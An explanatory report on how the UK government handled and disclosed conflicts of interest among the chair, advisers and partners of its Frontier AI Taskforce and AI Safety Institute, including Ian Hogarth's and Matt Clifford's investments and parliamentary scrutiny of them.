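The committee criticised DSIT for setting no deadline for confirming publicly that the mitigations were complete, and for publishing too little about the kinds of mitigation it was using. The peers accepted that the government had to balance transparency against privacy. But they thought that more openness at the start would answer many of the questions about the integrity of the government's AI work, and would let appointees deal with questions about their finances "directly and with confidence".

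They therefore recommended two things for all high-profile government roles in AI. The government should publish more high-level information about the types of mitigation it was arranging, and within six months of each appointment it should confirm in a public statement that the mitigations were complete. (The same chapter made a separate recommendation on regulatory capture.)

The committee's request was modest. DSIT could have met it with half a page explaining that Hogarth had agreed to sell certain investments, stay out of certain purchasing decisions and keep official information confidential, and that he had now done everything required. The committee did not ask for the joint statement, the names of the companies or the value of any stake. The deadline was the more useful part of the recommendation, because it would have given the department and the appointee a reason to hurry.

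The committee did not explain what should happen if a sale took longer than six months. An official who must sell private shares by a publicly known date is in a weak bargaining position. A sensible version of the rule would require a statement at six months listing any holdings still unsold.

Hogarth started in mid-June 2023, so his six months to complete the sales ran out in the same week that Munby appeared before the Commons committee. She was still speaking of the sales in the future tense. Unless he completed all of them within a day or so of her evidence, DSIT would have missed the deadline for the appointment that had prompted it.

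### The government's reply

The government replied in a letter from Donelan dated 17 April 2024, with a longer response attached. According to Parliament's record of the UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024), it was published on 2 May. Donelan (2024) promised a response to each of the committee's recommendations, but the department addressed seven of the committee's findings and recommendations together, in three paragraphs under the heading "Open or closed models". The first two paragraphs were about competition and open-source AI.

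The third was about conflicts of interest. The government agreed that it was important to guard against them and protect the integrity of its work. Beyond that, it said only that everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts, and that the institute mitigated them through a process agreed with the permanent secretary.

The government's response did not mention the recommendation of a public statement within six months, nor did it promise to publish more about the types of mitigation. The committee had asked what the public would be told about people in high-profile roles, but the department described what new researchers had to disclose to the department. It is not clear that this process covered Hogarth, who chaired the institute and had made his own agreement with Munby.

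The department gave no reason for leaving the recommendation out. It may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, since Hogarth had by then been chair for ten months and DSIT had published no such statement about him. Or the officials who drafted the response may have been concentrating on copyright, computing power and the other large subjects in the report, and did not notice that a general assurance failed to answer a specific proposal.

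Stowell replied to Donelan on 2 May. She was "disappointed" that the government had made no public commitment to stronger safeguards against regulatory capture, and she wrote that these needed to "go beyond declaring interests". She thought even an unfounded perception that policy makers were close to technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust. She did not repeat the six-month proposal and instead made a more ambitious request for outside challenge to the government's AI policies and standards. The inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Large language models*, lists one further reply from Donelan, dated 16 May. A Labour government took office after the general election in July.

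### Sixteen months

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published Hogarth's interests on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after the government announced his appointment and about ten months after the committee's deadline. The public therefore had no official list of the companies involved until about eight weeks before his first term was due to end on 11 December.

The register did, however, contain more than the committee had asked for. As well as the types of mitigation, it named the companies, explained the pricing rule and confirmed which shares Hogarth had sold. Munby had publicly told MPs that he had agreed to sell everything within the Taskforce's scope, but the register showed that he still owned his Stability AI shares, under an arrangement that denied him any personal gain. MPs who relied on her account in December 2023 would therefore have had a slightly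 wrong understanding of the outcome for ten months.

The committee's rule would also have partly made up for the missing sale dates, because a public statement in December 2023 would at least have shown which sales he had completed by then.

It is unclear why DSIT published the register when it did. On the register's web page, the department explains that the Cabinet Office's code requires appointees to declare their interests, but that code had applied to Hogarth since his first day. Hogarth and Munby had both indicated that details might follow once the sales were complete, so perhaps the last sale had only just gone through. The new ministers may have been more willing to publish than the old ones, or the committee's pressure may have had a delayed effect. DSIT opened a collection of such registers that week, so a general change of policy seems more likely than a decision about Hogarth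 alone.

Stowell wrote to Munby again on 29 October, eleven days after the register appeared (*Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby*, 2024). When the Lords debated the committee's report on 21 November, she said she was pleased that DSIT had published the conflicts of interest of "key senior figures" and thought it set a really good example (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). Lord Vallance, the science minister, answered for the government at some length but did not respond to this point or commit to how quickly DSIT would publish the interests of the next person it appointed.

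Vallance mentioned that the institute had that week published a detailed report on its pre-release testing of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By then, the public could look up whether the institute's chair stood to gain from a favourable result and find that he had sold his Anthropic shares. Five weeks earlier, that information was not in any register.

### Was the secrecy justified?

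The case for secrecy depends on what DSIT would have published. Munby was worried that disclosure could move the market. If a start-up is raising money and potential investors hear that the chair of the government's AI taskforce is selling his shares in it, some may suspect that he has seen something alarming in the company's models. A buyer who knows that he must sell may also offer him less.

These concerns are reasonable objections to publishing each sale as it happens, but much weaker reasons for withholding the terms of the agreement. The government had already announced in June 2023 that Hogarth would sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools, so investors knew that sales were coming. Publishing the rule that forced him to sell would have made the sales look less suspicious. DSIT had also fixed the price at the June value, which should have limited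 what a buyer could gain by haggling.

Privacy deserves more weight than the committee's critics of government secrecy might give it. Hogarth was doing an unpaid job that had already cost him money, and a full list of his investments would have revealed a good deal about his finances and his wife's. If a department publishes too much, the next expert may decline the job. But DSIT avoided most of these problems in the register by leaving out the value of every stake and giving no full list of the investments it judged out of scope, and it could have done the same in 2023.

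Stowell's argument that disclosure protects the appointee also has a limit. If DSIT had published the list in October 2023, newspapers could have reported, days before the Bletchley Park summit, that the man in charge of testing AI models for the government had invested in Anthropic and might not have finished selling. That story would have been uncomfortable for him, which is probably the best reason for waiting until the sales were done, but it justifies a delay of only weeks or a few months. The discomfort would also have come from a real conflict that the public had a legitimate interest in knowing about.

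Her argument is persuasive over a longer period. When she asked Hogarth about his conflicts in public, he described the review and mentioned divestments but gave no specific terms that anyone could check. Otherwise he relied on his respect for Munby and an assurance that both of them were trying to be "whiter than white". With a published summary, he could have told the committee that he had agreed to sell four holdings at a fixed price and to stay out of certain decisions, and anyone could have checked his answer against the document. Without one, he had nothing to show a critic who assumed the worst about the agreement.

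The private meeting was a reasonable compromise because it let a few legislators question Munby about the details without exposing the companies, though everyone else then had to trust the legislators as well as the department. It also provides some evidence that secrecy was unnecessary. The peers had discussed the arrangement with the official who negotiated it, were sympathetic to Hogarth, and accepted that he had a right to some privacy. They would probably not have recommended publishing the types of mitigation two or three months later if Munby had shown them that doing so would cause serious damage.

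## The UK Taskforce's other advisers, researchers and partners

Hogarth had his own agreement, which DSIT eventually summarised in public. For everyone else who advised or worked for the Taskforce in 2023, the government offered one general assurance. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) promised that all appointments would comply with DSIT's normal conflicts of interest policy, and that the standard business appointment rules would apply when they ended. The appointees included a former OpenAI researcher and a professor whose institute had taken money from Google, and a research director recruited from Google DeepMind joined within a few months.

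### The expert advisory board

The progress report, published on 7 September 2023, named the first seven members of an expert advisory board. Three were national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Van Someren had earlier invested venture capital in young technology companies, so he may have had interests to declare, but the journalists who investigated the board that autumn did not mention him. A fourth member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. She joined to advise on AI in medicine, and nobody reported any link between her and a developer.

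The other three did have links to AI developers. Yoshua Bengio founded and directed Mila, a Montreal research institute that Google helped fund. Paul Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on making models do what people intend. Matt Clifford, the vice chair, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment company whose backers included two of DeepMind's founders.

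The board's influence is hard to judge because the progress report describes its members but not its powers. The board outlasted the Taskforce, as the UK government announced on 2 November in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the same board would advise UK AISI.

### What The Citizens alleged

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* reported the findings of an investigation by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit. The longer version, The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), called the Taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest to Big Tech and government". Its evidence was much more mixed than that phrase suggests, and some of it did not involve technology companies.

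The best-documented claim was about Bengio. According to The Citizens, Google gave Mila $4.5 million over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020 and another $1.5 million in 2022. The first two grants are real, but the amounts seem to be in Canadian dollars. *Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put the first grant at US$3.36 million, about what 4.5 million Canadian dollars were then worth. Mila later described the sum as "$4.5M US", probably by mistake. BetaKit's *Google Canada commits $3.9 million CAD to AI research institute Mila* put the second grant at 3.9 million Canadian dollars, or US$3 million. Reading The Citizens' figures as US dollars would therefore overstate these two grants by about a third. The third figure presumably comes from an expanded partnership with Google that Mila has also announced, which covers climate change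 and sustainable agriculture among other subjects.

Google owns DeepMind, so this was a financial tie to a frontier developer. Investissement Québec's *Google invests 4.5 million dollars in AI research in Montreal* shows that the tie was in one respect closer than Byline Times reported, because the 2016 money included the renewal of a research award to Bengio himself. The second grant, announced in 2020, was at or near the end of its three years when he joined the board. An adviser whose institute hoped for another grant might hesitate to criticise Google's models.

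The temptation was probably weak. The 2020 grant came to about 1.3 million Canadian dollars a year for an institute that claimed 519 researchers, or roughly 2,500 dollars each. Grants to an institute also don't make its director richer the way shares would. Even so, the government could have mentioned the grants when it announced his appointment. His role also soon grew, and by February 2024 he was chairing an international scientific report on AI safety for which UK AISI provided the secretariat.

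The Citizens also pointed out that Bengio had co-founded Element AI, which the business software firm ServiceNow bought in 2020, and that he still advised ServiceNow on research. ServiceNow sells to British public bodies, but it was not one of the frontier developers whose models the Taskforce had been set up to test. Byline Times left the claim out.

### David Krueger's research money

David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped the Taskforce plan its research before the summit but did not sit on the advisory board. Byline Times reported that he had "personally received approximately $2.3M" from effective altruist bodies. In The Citizens' breakdown, Open Philanthropy made two grants, of $1 million and $250,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $880,000, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $200,000, and the EA Foundation Fund gave $10,000. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker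 funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid for much of the AI safety research of this period.

At least two of the five grants did not go to Krueger "personally". Open Philanthropy recommended the $250,000 grant to the University of Cambridge, over four years, to support his machine learning research. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) records up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing at his laboratory. Professors normally receive research money this way and cannot spend it on themselves. The source for the other three grants, worth $1.89 million, is The Citizens' own list, which omits a $140,050 grant from Open Philanthropy to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its collaboration with Krueger.

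Both versions of the investigation added that Krueger had helped to obtain a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, where he had studied under Bengio. The grant record, Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017), confirms the amount but does not name Krueger. It mentions conversations with Bengio and "several of his students", so Krueger may well have played a part. Bengio's connection to the grant is much clearer, as $1.6 million of it was for him and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and Open Philanthropy saw "significant overlap" between his view of AI safety and its own. The Citizens focused on Bengio's ties to Google and Krueger's ties to effective altruism, but Bengio had received substantial research funding from both Google and Open Philanthropy.

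None of Krueger's grants came from a company whose models the Taskforce might test. The grants are mainly evidence of an intellectual commitment, but a researcher whose laboratory depends on funders who worry about catastrophic risk also has a practical reason to keep treating that risk as important. If this affected his advice, it would have made him harder on OpenAI and Google. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but that is a weak reason to suspect Krueger of favouring the company.

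The Citizens asked why the government had not chosen researchers with a different outlook on AI. This was a better question than any it asked about the size of the grants, because it would have been just as relevant if Krueger had received no money. Krueger left early. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, thanked him for six months' work and said he was returning to academia and advocacy.

### The unanswered question about OpenAI

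Christiano left OpenAI, a frontier developer, in 2021, about two years before he joined the board. Under the American impartiality rule, which covers only the previous year, this professional tie would no longer have counted on its own.

A remaining stake in OpenAI would have mattered more. Technology companies often pay researchers partly in equity, which they can sometimes keep after leaving. Byline Times asked DSIT whether Christiano kept any financial interest in OpenAI and what the "normal" conflicts of interest policy meant in practice. DSIT did not answer either question.

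The investigation found a past job but did not prove a financial tie, and DSIT's silence is not evidence that he had a stake. The policy on direct appointments let people declare their interests in confidence, and officials may have applied the same approach to the advisory board. But the question was fair, and if he had no stake, DSIT could have settled it by saying so. If he did have one, an adviser to the government's testing programme stood to gain from the success of one of the companies it meant to test.

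### The Alignment Research Center

After leaving OpenAI, Christiano co-founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became a separate organisation, METR. ARC Evals was among the Taskforce's first partners, and the government announced the partnership and Christiano's appointment to the board in the same progress report.

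ARC Evals had tested unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. Hardly anyone else had done this kind of work in 2023. The Taskforce wanted to assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit, so it would have had good reason to approach ARC Evals even if Christiano had never joined the board.

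His two roles still created a conflict. If the board had discussed whether the Taskforce should test mainly for autonomous replication or for help with cyber-attacks, choosing replication would have brought more work and prestige to the organisation he had founded. He could have benefited without owning anything, because founders care whether their organisations succeed. This professional tie to one of the Taskforce's partners was separate from his old job at OpenAI.

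To remedy this, Christiano could have stayed out of discussions about ARC Evals and still advised on everything else, with very little loss to the Taskforce. He may have done so. The progress report describes him as the centre's co-founder and lists ARC Evals as a partner two sections later, so the government did not hide the overlap. But it did not explain who chose ARC Evals, whether Christiano took part or whether any money changed hands. The only safeguard it mentioned was the general promise about DSIT's policy.

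ARC Evals also needed the developers' cooperation, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the company's permission. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not get access again. The progress report argued that evaluations should come from "a neutral third party" so that AI companies were not "marking their own homework". ARC Evals was independent in that none of the companies owned it, but they could prevent its most important work by refusing it access.

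Hogarth reported in February 2024 that UK AISI had begun testing models before release. Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs* cited an April Politico report that the institute had not yet been able to test models extensively before release, despite the companies' promises at Bletchley. Good relations with the developers were therefore useful to the institute, so friendly contact was not necessarily a sign of bias.

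### Faculty and the other partners

The Taskforce's other early partners included RAND, a research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the security firm Trail of Bits' work with the Taskforce, had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI. The Collective Intelligence Project seconded its two co-founders to the Taskforce to develop tests of AI's effects on society. Hogarth (2023) counted 11 partner organisations by 30 October 2023, and there were more than 20 by February 2024.

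IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported new contracts with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty. The Faculty contract is directly relevant to Hogarth's own agreement because he had owned shares in the company, which DSIT classed as out of scope. Clifford had also owned shares in Faculty. The government announced the contracts on 18 October, and the next day Munby was still "putting in place" the mitigations for Hogarth's investments.

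Faculty was a supplier to the Taskforce within about four months of Hogarth becoming chair. Without a sale date, outsiders cannot tell whether he still held his shares when the Taskforce awarded the contract. If he did, he had a financial interest in a company the Taskforce was hiring, and the terms DSIT later published would have required him to stay out of the decision. If he had already sold them, he no longer had a financial conflict. The "None declared" under procurements in his register is consistent with a sale before the contract, though DSIT may have meant something narrower by it.

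The government's announcement of the contracts said that Hogarth and DSIT had a responsibility to "identify and address" any actual, potential or perceived interests that might conflict with his public duties, according to The Citizens. Officials presumably foresaw that conflicts might be raised. A statement that Hogarth had sold his Faculty shares, or had taken no part in choosing the company, would have been far more useful than a reminder of his duties.

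The AI Security Institute's own links with developers later became financial. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research into keeping AI systems under control, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers. OpenAI and Microsoft joined afterwards, and the institute puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million out of £27 million. The money goes to research grants, but the arrangement still ties a public body to companies whose models it tests, and declarations by individual researchers would not address that conflict.

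### Researchers from the developers

By September 2023 the Taskforce had hired researchers with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft. In February 2024 Hogarth announced that Geoffrey Irving would become a research director. Irving had led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, and before that a safety team at OpenAI. Jade Leung had already joined from OpenAI. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who became a research director alongside Irving, had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up.

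The institute was proud of its staff's experience of frontier AI. Hogarth called their total years of experience its "core KPI", and the figure had risen from 150 to 168 since November. People can gain such experience at universities and non-profits, but much of it comes from working for AI developers, so hiring people with the professional ties that worried the institute's critics also raised the total.

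A researcher who has just left a developer may have a conflict of interest because she owns shares in it, feels loyal to former colleagues (or resents them), or hopes to go back. Selling the shares removes the first conflict, but in 2024 this was much easier for someone leaving Google, which is publicly traded, than for someone leaving a private company such as OpenAI. The business appointment rules offer some protection when she hopes to return. Loyalty is harder to deal with, except by giving the work to somebody else.

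With so few senior staff, reassigning work created its own problems. If Irving had joined the American institute, the impartiality rule would probably have required clearance before he worked on tests of Google's models in his first year, but it would not have covered his older job at OpenAI. A permanent ban on testing any former employer's models would have barred Irving from testing either company's models and Leung from testing OpenAI's.

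The declaration rule in Donelan's reply to the House of Lords committee, published in May 2024, applied to everyone joining UK AISI's research unit, so it would cover Irving and Leung. It is less clear whether the rule covered the advisory board or staff on loan from partner organisations. Donelan did not explain in the reply whether a past job counted as a conflict, how conflicts were usually mitigated, or whether researchers had to update their declarations when the institute started testing another company's model.

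It also did not promise to make any of this public. It is unclear whether DSIT has ever published a researcher's declaration, shareholdings or recusals. Withholding a junior researcher's finances is reasonable, and most governments would do so. The case for privacy is weaker for research directors, who shape what the institute tests and how. DSIT could also have published totals without identifying anybody, such as how many recruits had declared shares in a developer and how many had sold them.

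### Silicon Valley and the Prime Minister

In September 2023 Politico Europe published an article on Silicon Valley's influence over Rishi Sunak's AI plans. Byline Times referred its readers to it for further concerns about the Alignment Research Center and "Silicon Valley doomers", people in the technology industry who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. This complaint was about the government's whole approach and would still apply if the advisers had sold all their shares.

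Company leaders had access to Sunak. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a meeting at Downing Street in May 2023 with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. The government named Hogarth as Taskforce chair in June, a month after the Downing Street meeting. This timing is consistent with the executives having persuaded Sunak to worry about AI, but he may equally have invited them because he was already worried.

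The executives had no conflict of interest in these meetings, because everyone in the room knew whom they worked for and ministers are supposed to hear from the companies they may regulate. The danger is regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without anyone having a secret interest, if ministers hear the same view from the companies and from their own advisers.

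The Citizens argued that large technology companies gain from talk of distant catastrophe, because it distracts from present harms such as biased algorithms and disinformation, and helps the companies to "pull up the drawbridge" against smaller rivals. The second claim is more convincing, because Google can afford expensive safety rules more easily than a start-up can. But testing before release can also delay a company's products and expose their faults, so it would be odd to want it for purely commercial reasons. Bengio was also proposing research on AI safety to Open Philanthropy in 2017, long before Britain had a testing programme to influence.

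The government also consulted people with other views. The expert panel that reviewed its paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) included Bengio and Christiano, but also Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. In October 2023 the Taskforce named Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, as a research director. By February she and the institute had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could concentrate on other projects. In its reply to the Lords committee, the government accepted that the institute needed "a diverse range of skills and people" and promised to appoint more experts on AI's social effects. This was a more relevant answer to a complaint about shared outlook than the declaration rule, because a sincere belief that AI may cause a catastrophe is not a conflict of interest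 that a researcher would have to declare.

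## Matt Clifford's holdings, from the AI Safety Summit to Anthropic

Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, kept his job as a venture investor while he held a series of public posts. His holdings were mostly shares in young technology companies that might gain if the government spent more on AI or regulated it lightly, and in 2024 the government asked him how it should promote AI. None of the investments DSIT has named is in a frontier developer. His clearest tie to one came in September 2026, when he took a job at Anthropic and briefly planned to keep chairing a public agency that was an Anthropic customer.

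### Overlapping roles

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies and invests in those companies. In July 2022 he became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. The dates of his government roles come mainly from DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025).

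| Role | Dates |
|---|---|
| Co-founder, Entrepreneur First | Chief executive, then non-executive chair from 2026 |
| Chair, ARIA | From July 2022; resigned in September 2026 |
| Prime Minister's representative to the AI Safety Summit | 1 August to 2 November 2023 |
| Vice-chair, advisory board of the Taskforce and then UK AISI | From September 2023; end date unclear |
| Lead reviewer, AI Opportunities Action Plan | 22 July to 3 September 2024 |
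| Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | From 13 January 2025; left later that year |
| Managing director of international affairs, Anthropic | Announced on 2 September 2026 |

Clifford was open about his profession. When he gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023, its chair introduced him as chief executive of Entrepreneur First and chair of ARIA. Clifford said he would finish his summit job that Friday and go "back to private sector life". However, he still chaired ARIA and, by DSIT's dates, had joined UK AISI's advisory board five days before the hearing.

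ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023), dated 8 September, lists Clifford's roles at Entrepreneur First, the summit and the Taskforce. ARIA also collected details of personal shareholdings but did not publish them, so the public could not see what he owned.

Two of DeepMind's founders reportedly invested in Entrepreneur First. The concern is that this gave Clifford a reason to stay on good terms with them, because an investment firm wants its early backers to invest again, or at least recommend it to others. The investment gave him no stake in DeepMind, so he did not profit when the company did well. In 2023 he was working on an agreement under which nine AI developers, including Google DeepMind, would let governments test new models before release.

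This was a fairly weak tie. It is unclear how much the founders invested or whether they still had a stake in 2023, and the agreement involved testing that DeepMind might have preferred to avoid, which Clifford described to MPs as "quite intrusive". The government as a whole favoured voluntary commitments at the time, so the agreement's voluntary nature is weak evidence that he went easy on the companies. Announcing the investment when he took the summit job would probably have been enough to address the tie.

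### The request about Faculty

On 12 September 2024, nine days after Clifford finished work on the Action Plan, DSIT received a freedom of information request about him and Saul Klein, a venture capitalist who also had a position at the department. Both men held shares in Faculty, an AI company that had won a contract from the Taskforce the previous autumn. The requester quoted an earlier assurance from DSIT that both had "declared all relevant conflicts of interest" to the permanent secretary, and asked for the declarations, the correspondence about them, and the number of potential conflicts officials had identified for the Action Plan.

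According to DSIT's *Response* (2024), the department published Clifford's register on 10 October, the day it replied, in recognition of "the wider public interest". It then formally refused to send the requester the same information, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts anything the applicant can get elsewhere. The requester lost nothing by this, but the register came out eleven months after the summit and five weeks after Clifford had finished the review, too late for anyone to question his shareholdings while he was doing either job.

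The request may also help explain why Ian Hogarth's register followed eight days later. After publishing one prominent adviser's interests, DSIT would have found it hard to justify keeping the other's private.

DSIT had already published Klein's declaration in its annual report for the year to March 2024. The requester also asked for any correspondence about it between Klein and the permanent secretary from March and April 2023, and DSIT replied that it held none. Officials may still have assessed his Faculty shares in a meeting or on a form, but outsiders had no correspondence from which to check their reasoning.

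The department also withheld some details as personal data, including Clifford's home address, his banking arrangements and the value of his shareholdings. The public doesn't need his address or banking arrangements, but the value of his shareholdings affects how serious a conflict of interest is. The register would show the same entry for an adviser with £500 of Faculty shares, who has little reason to favour the company, as for one with £500,000, who has a strong reason. DSIT could have given a broad range for each holding and still protected most of Clifford's privacy.

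DSIT had no count of the conflicts it had identified. It referred the requester to section 11 of Clifford's terms of appointment for the review, which it released with the response and described as containing "comprehensive and robust mitigations".

### What Clifford owned

By February 2025 DSIT's register listed 40 direct investments, including Faculty, which it marked as "now divested in full". It also listed four companies that Clifford held through a partnership called EF3 Holdings, and six private funds.

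None of the 44 companies was a frontier developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but several had a lot to gain from AI policy. Helsing makes AI systems for the military, Tractable uses AI to assess damage for insurers, and the San Francisco Compute Company sells access to the chips on which developers train models. Others, such as the childcare company Koru Kids, had little to do with AI policy.

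The funds are harder to judge because DSIT did not list what they owned. One was Plural Platform, from Hogarth's venture firm, so Clifford, the vice-chair of UK AISI's advisory board, had money invested with the institute's chair. Both men also had an interest in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chairs. Each link made Clifford a slightly less independent check on Hogarth, though neither gave him a reason to favour a frontier developer.

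Faculty was the most awkward holding because it sold services to the government. It is unclear when Clifford bought his shares. If he already owned them in October 2023, when the Taskforce gave Faculty a contract, he held shares in one of the Taskforce's suppliers while serving as vice-chair of its advisory board. There is no evidence that he had any say in the contract, and an advisory board would not normally choose suppliers. The conflict would still have needed a recorded recusal, and the register has no mitigation terms for his work on the board or at the summit.

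### A freeze on buying and selling

When Clifford became Prime Minister Keir Starmer's AI adviser in January 2025, he agreed to new terms, which DSIT reproduced in the register. They covered a much wider range of companies than Hogarth's agreement. They applied to any company if a significant part of its business was developing or deploying AI applications, training models, making safety tools, teaching digital skills in Britain, or building computing and digital infrastructure.

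Clifford could keep most of his in-scope holdings, whereas Hogarth had to give up the benefit of his. While he was adviser, Clifford could not make new in-scope investments, take part in decisions to buy or sell, or change the size of a stake without the permanent secretary's written agreement. If she let him sell, she could decide whether he could keep any gain made since his appointment. He had to stay out of all public sector procurement decisions, even those that did not involve companies he part-owned.

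This freeze stops an adviser from trading on what he learns in government, but he can still profit from his own advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that he owns £50,000 of shares in a start-up that rents out computing power, and advises ministers to buy more computing from small suppliers. They agree, and the shares double. He can't sell them without permission while he is adviser, but nothing in the terms prevents him from selling them for £100,000 after he leaves and keeping the profit.

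The terms also required Clifford to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest. He had dozens of technology investments, so a literal reading would have excluded him from most discussions of AI policy, which he was appointed to work on. DSIT presumably meant only decisions about particular companies. That rule is workable and reasonable, since a policy that helps the whole technology sector helps Clifford only as one investor among thousands. But DSIT did not explain where it drew the line, so it is unclear whether he would have had to withdraw from a decision about a subsidy for a narrow group of start-ups.

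Requiring Clifford to sell everything was impractical because he had interests in several hundred private companies, including those held through his firm. The government could have avoided the problem by choosing an adviser with fewer investments or by sharing the job among several people with different interests.

The agreement did require Clifford to use "reasonable endeavours" to sell his Faculty shares as soon as possible, and to agree with DSIT on what to do if he had not sold them within six months. The price could be no higher than the shares' value when he signed the agreement, which, unlike Hogarth's fixed price, allowed for a fall in their value. A weaker provision for companies that had not been valued in the past year let Clifford and the company set the price themselves, after he had discussed it with DSIT. Both could have reasons to prefer a particular figure, so an independent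 valuer would have been better.

The terms for Entrepreneur First were stricter in some ways than those for Hogarth's venture firm, Plural. Clifford had to stay out of the firm's investment decisions and could not advise its in-scope portfolio companies. The firm could not invest in any in-scope company that he had coached since his appointment. These restrictions continued for ten weeks after he left the post, but the permanent secretary could lift them early for a sub-sector if she was satisfied that he knew nothing confidential and commercially valuable about the government's plans for it.

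Ten weeks is short, because an adviser who leaves in January might know about a spending decision that ministers will not announce until the summer. The terms partly addressed this by requiring that, when he left, he discuss with the permanent secretary whether he had any such information and how it should affect his investments. This relied heavily on one conversation, and the public would see no record of it.

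DSIT did not expect Clifford's posts at UK AISI and ARIA to conflict with his job as adviser, though he had to tell the permanent secretary if he thought they did. All three were public roles, so any tension between promoting AI and testing it for danger was a policy matter and did not involve his private interests.

### The interests that DSIT left out

A few days after Clifford became adviser, the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale found gaps in the register. *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that he had joined the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital in June 2024, the month before he began the Action Plan. The £40 million fund invested in AI companies. Varun Chandra, Starmer's business adviser, had created it and reportedly still had an interest in it.

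DSIT told the newsletter that Clifford had left the fund, but the fund's website still listed him. Hakluyt Capital then said that he had stepped down the previous week, just as the newsletter began asking questions. Clifford said that the role was unpaid and that he had not attended any board meetings or advised on any AI company.

The headline is unfair to him. The newsletter said it understood that he had told DSIT about the role and that the department had left it out. ARIA had also listed the role publicly on 8 July 2024, two weeks before the review started, in a later edition of the register that had shown his summit role. ARIA listed it again in its 10 October edition, the same day DSIT published its own register without it. ARIA still left out personal shareholdings, so a reader needed both registers to find Clifford's roles and his shares.

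It is unclear why DSIT omitted the role. Its February register included Clifford's membership of an advisory committee at Samos Investments, another venture capital firm, which weakens any argument that an unpaid seat with no meetings was too trivial to list. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, told Democracy for Sale that the omissions were a "failure of government".

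The second, larger omission was the investments Clifford held through Entrepreneur First, which DSIT had not published, apparently because it considered them commercially sensitive. They included a stake of about 12 per cent in Accurx that Entrepreneur First held for him and other investors. Accurx had earned at least £27 million in four years by selling messaging and booking software to the National Health Service. Clifford said he had never been involved in any health policy related to its work.

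A DSIT spokesperson replied that Clifford had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full", and that the permanent secretary had agreed arrangements to reduce the risks, including "the ongoing divestment of financial interests in scope of his duties". The published terms required him to sell only his holding in Faculty, so the reply suggested a broader sale.

In March 2025 the newsletter Democracy for Sale obtained the full list of Clifford's interests through a freedom of information request. Its article *Revealed* counted 449 companies in which Entrepreneur First had stakes, and Clifford's own holdings brought the total to nearly 500. The article reports that many of the companies worked in health technology and life sciences, and does not mention a stake in a frontier AI developer. Neither Clifford nor DSIT had responded by publication.

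The number of holdings, 449, is a poor guide to how much money Clifford could make. He co-owned Entrepreneur First, so only part of each stake was his, and the firm invests in companies so young that many will fail. But he had said on LinkedIn that companies built at the firm were together worth more than $11 billion, and in venture investing a few successes usually produce most of the profit. A list of the ten most valuable holdings, with rough values, would have been more useful than the complete list of names.

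DSIT's release of the names in March also undermines its argument that they were too sensitive to publish in January. George Havenhand of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption argued that withholding hundreds of interests raised serious questions about whether DSIT was managing the conflicts robustly. It may well have been, but people outside the department could not tell.

Democracy for Sale also pointed to the Startup Coalition, an industry group that Google helps to fund. Entrepreneur First had stakes in at least eight companies involved in the coalition, and its chief operating officer sat on the coalition's board. The coalition supported the government's plan to let AI developers use copyrighted work without permission, and ministers met it about once a month to discuss AI regulation and copyright. Clifford was connected to this group, which shared some of Google's aims, only through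 a colleague and some small companies, so the connection is much weaker evidence of a conflict than his own investments.

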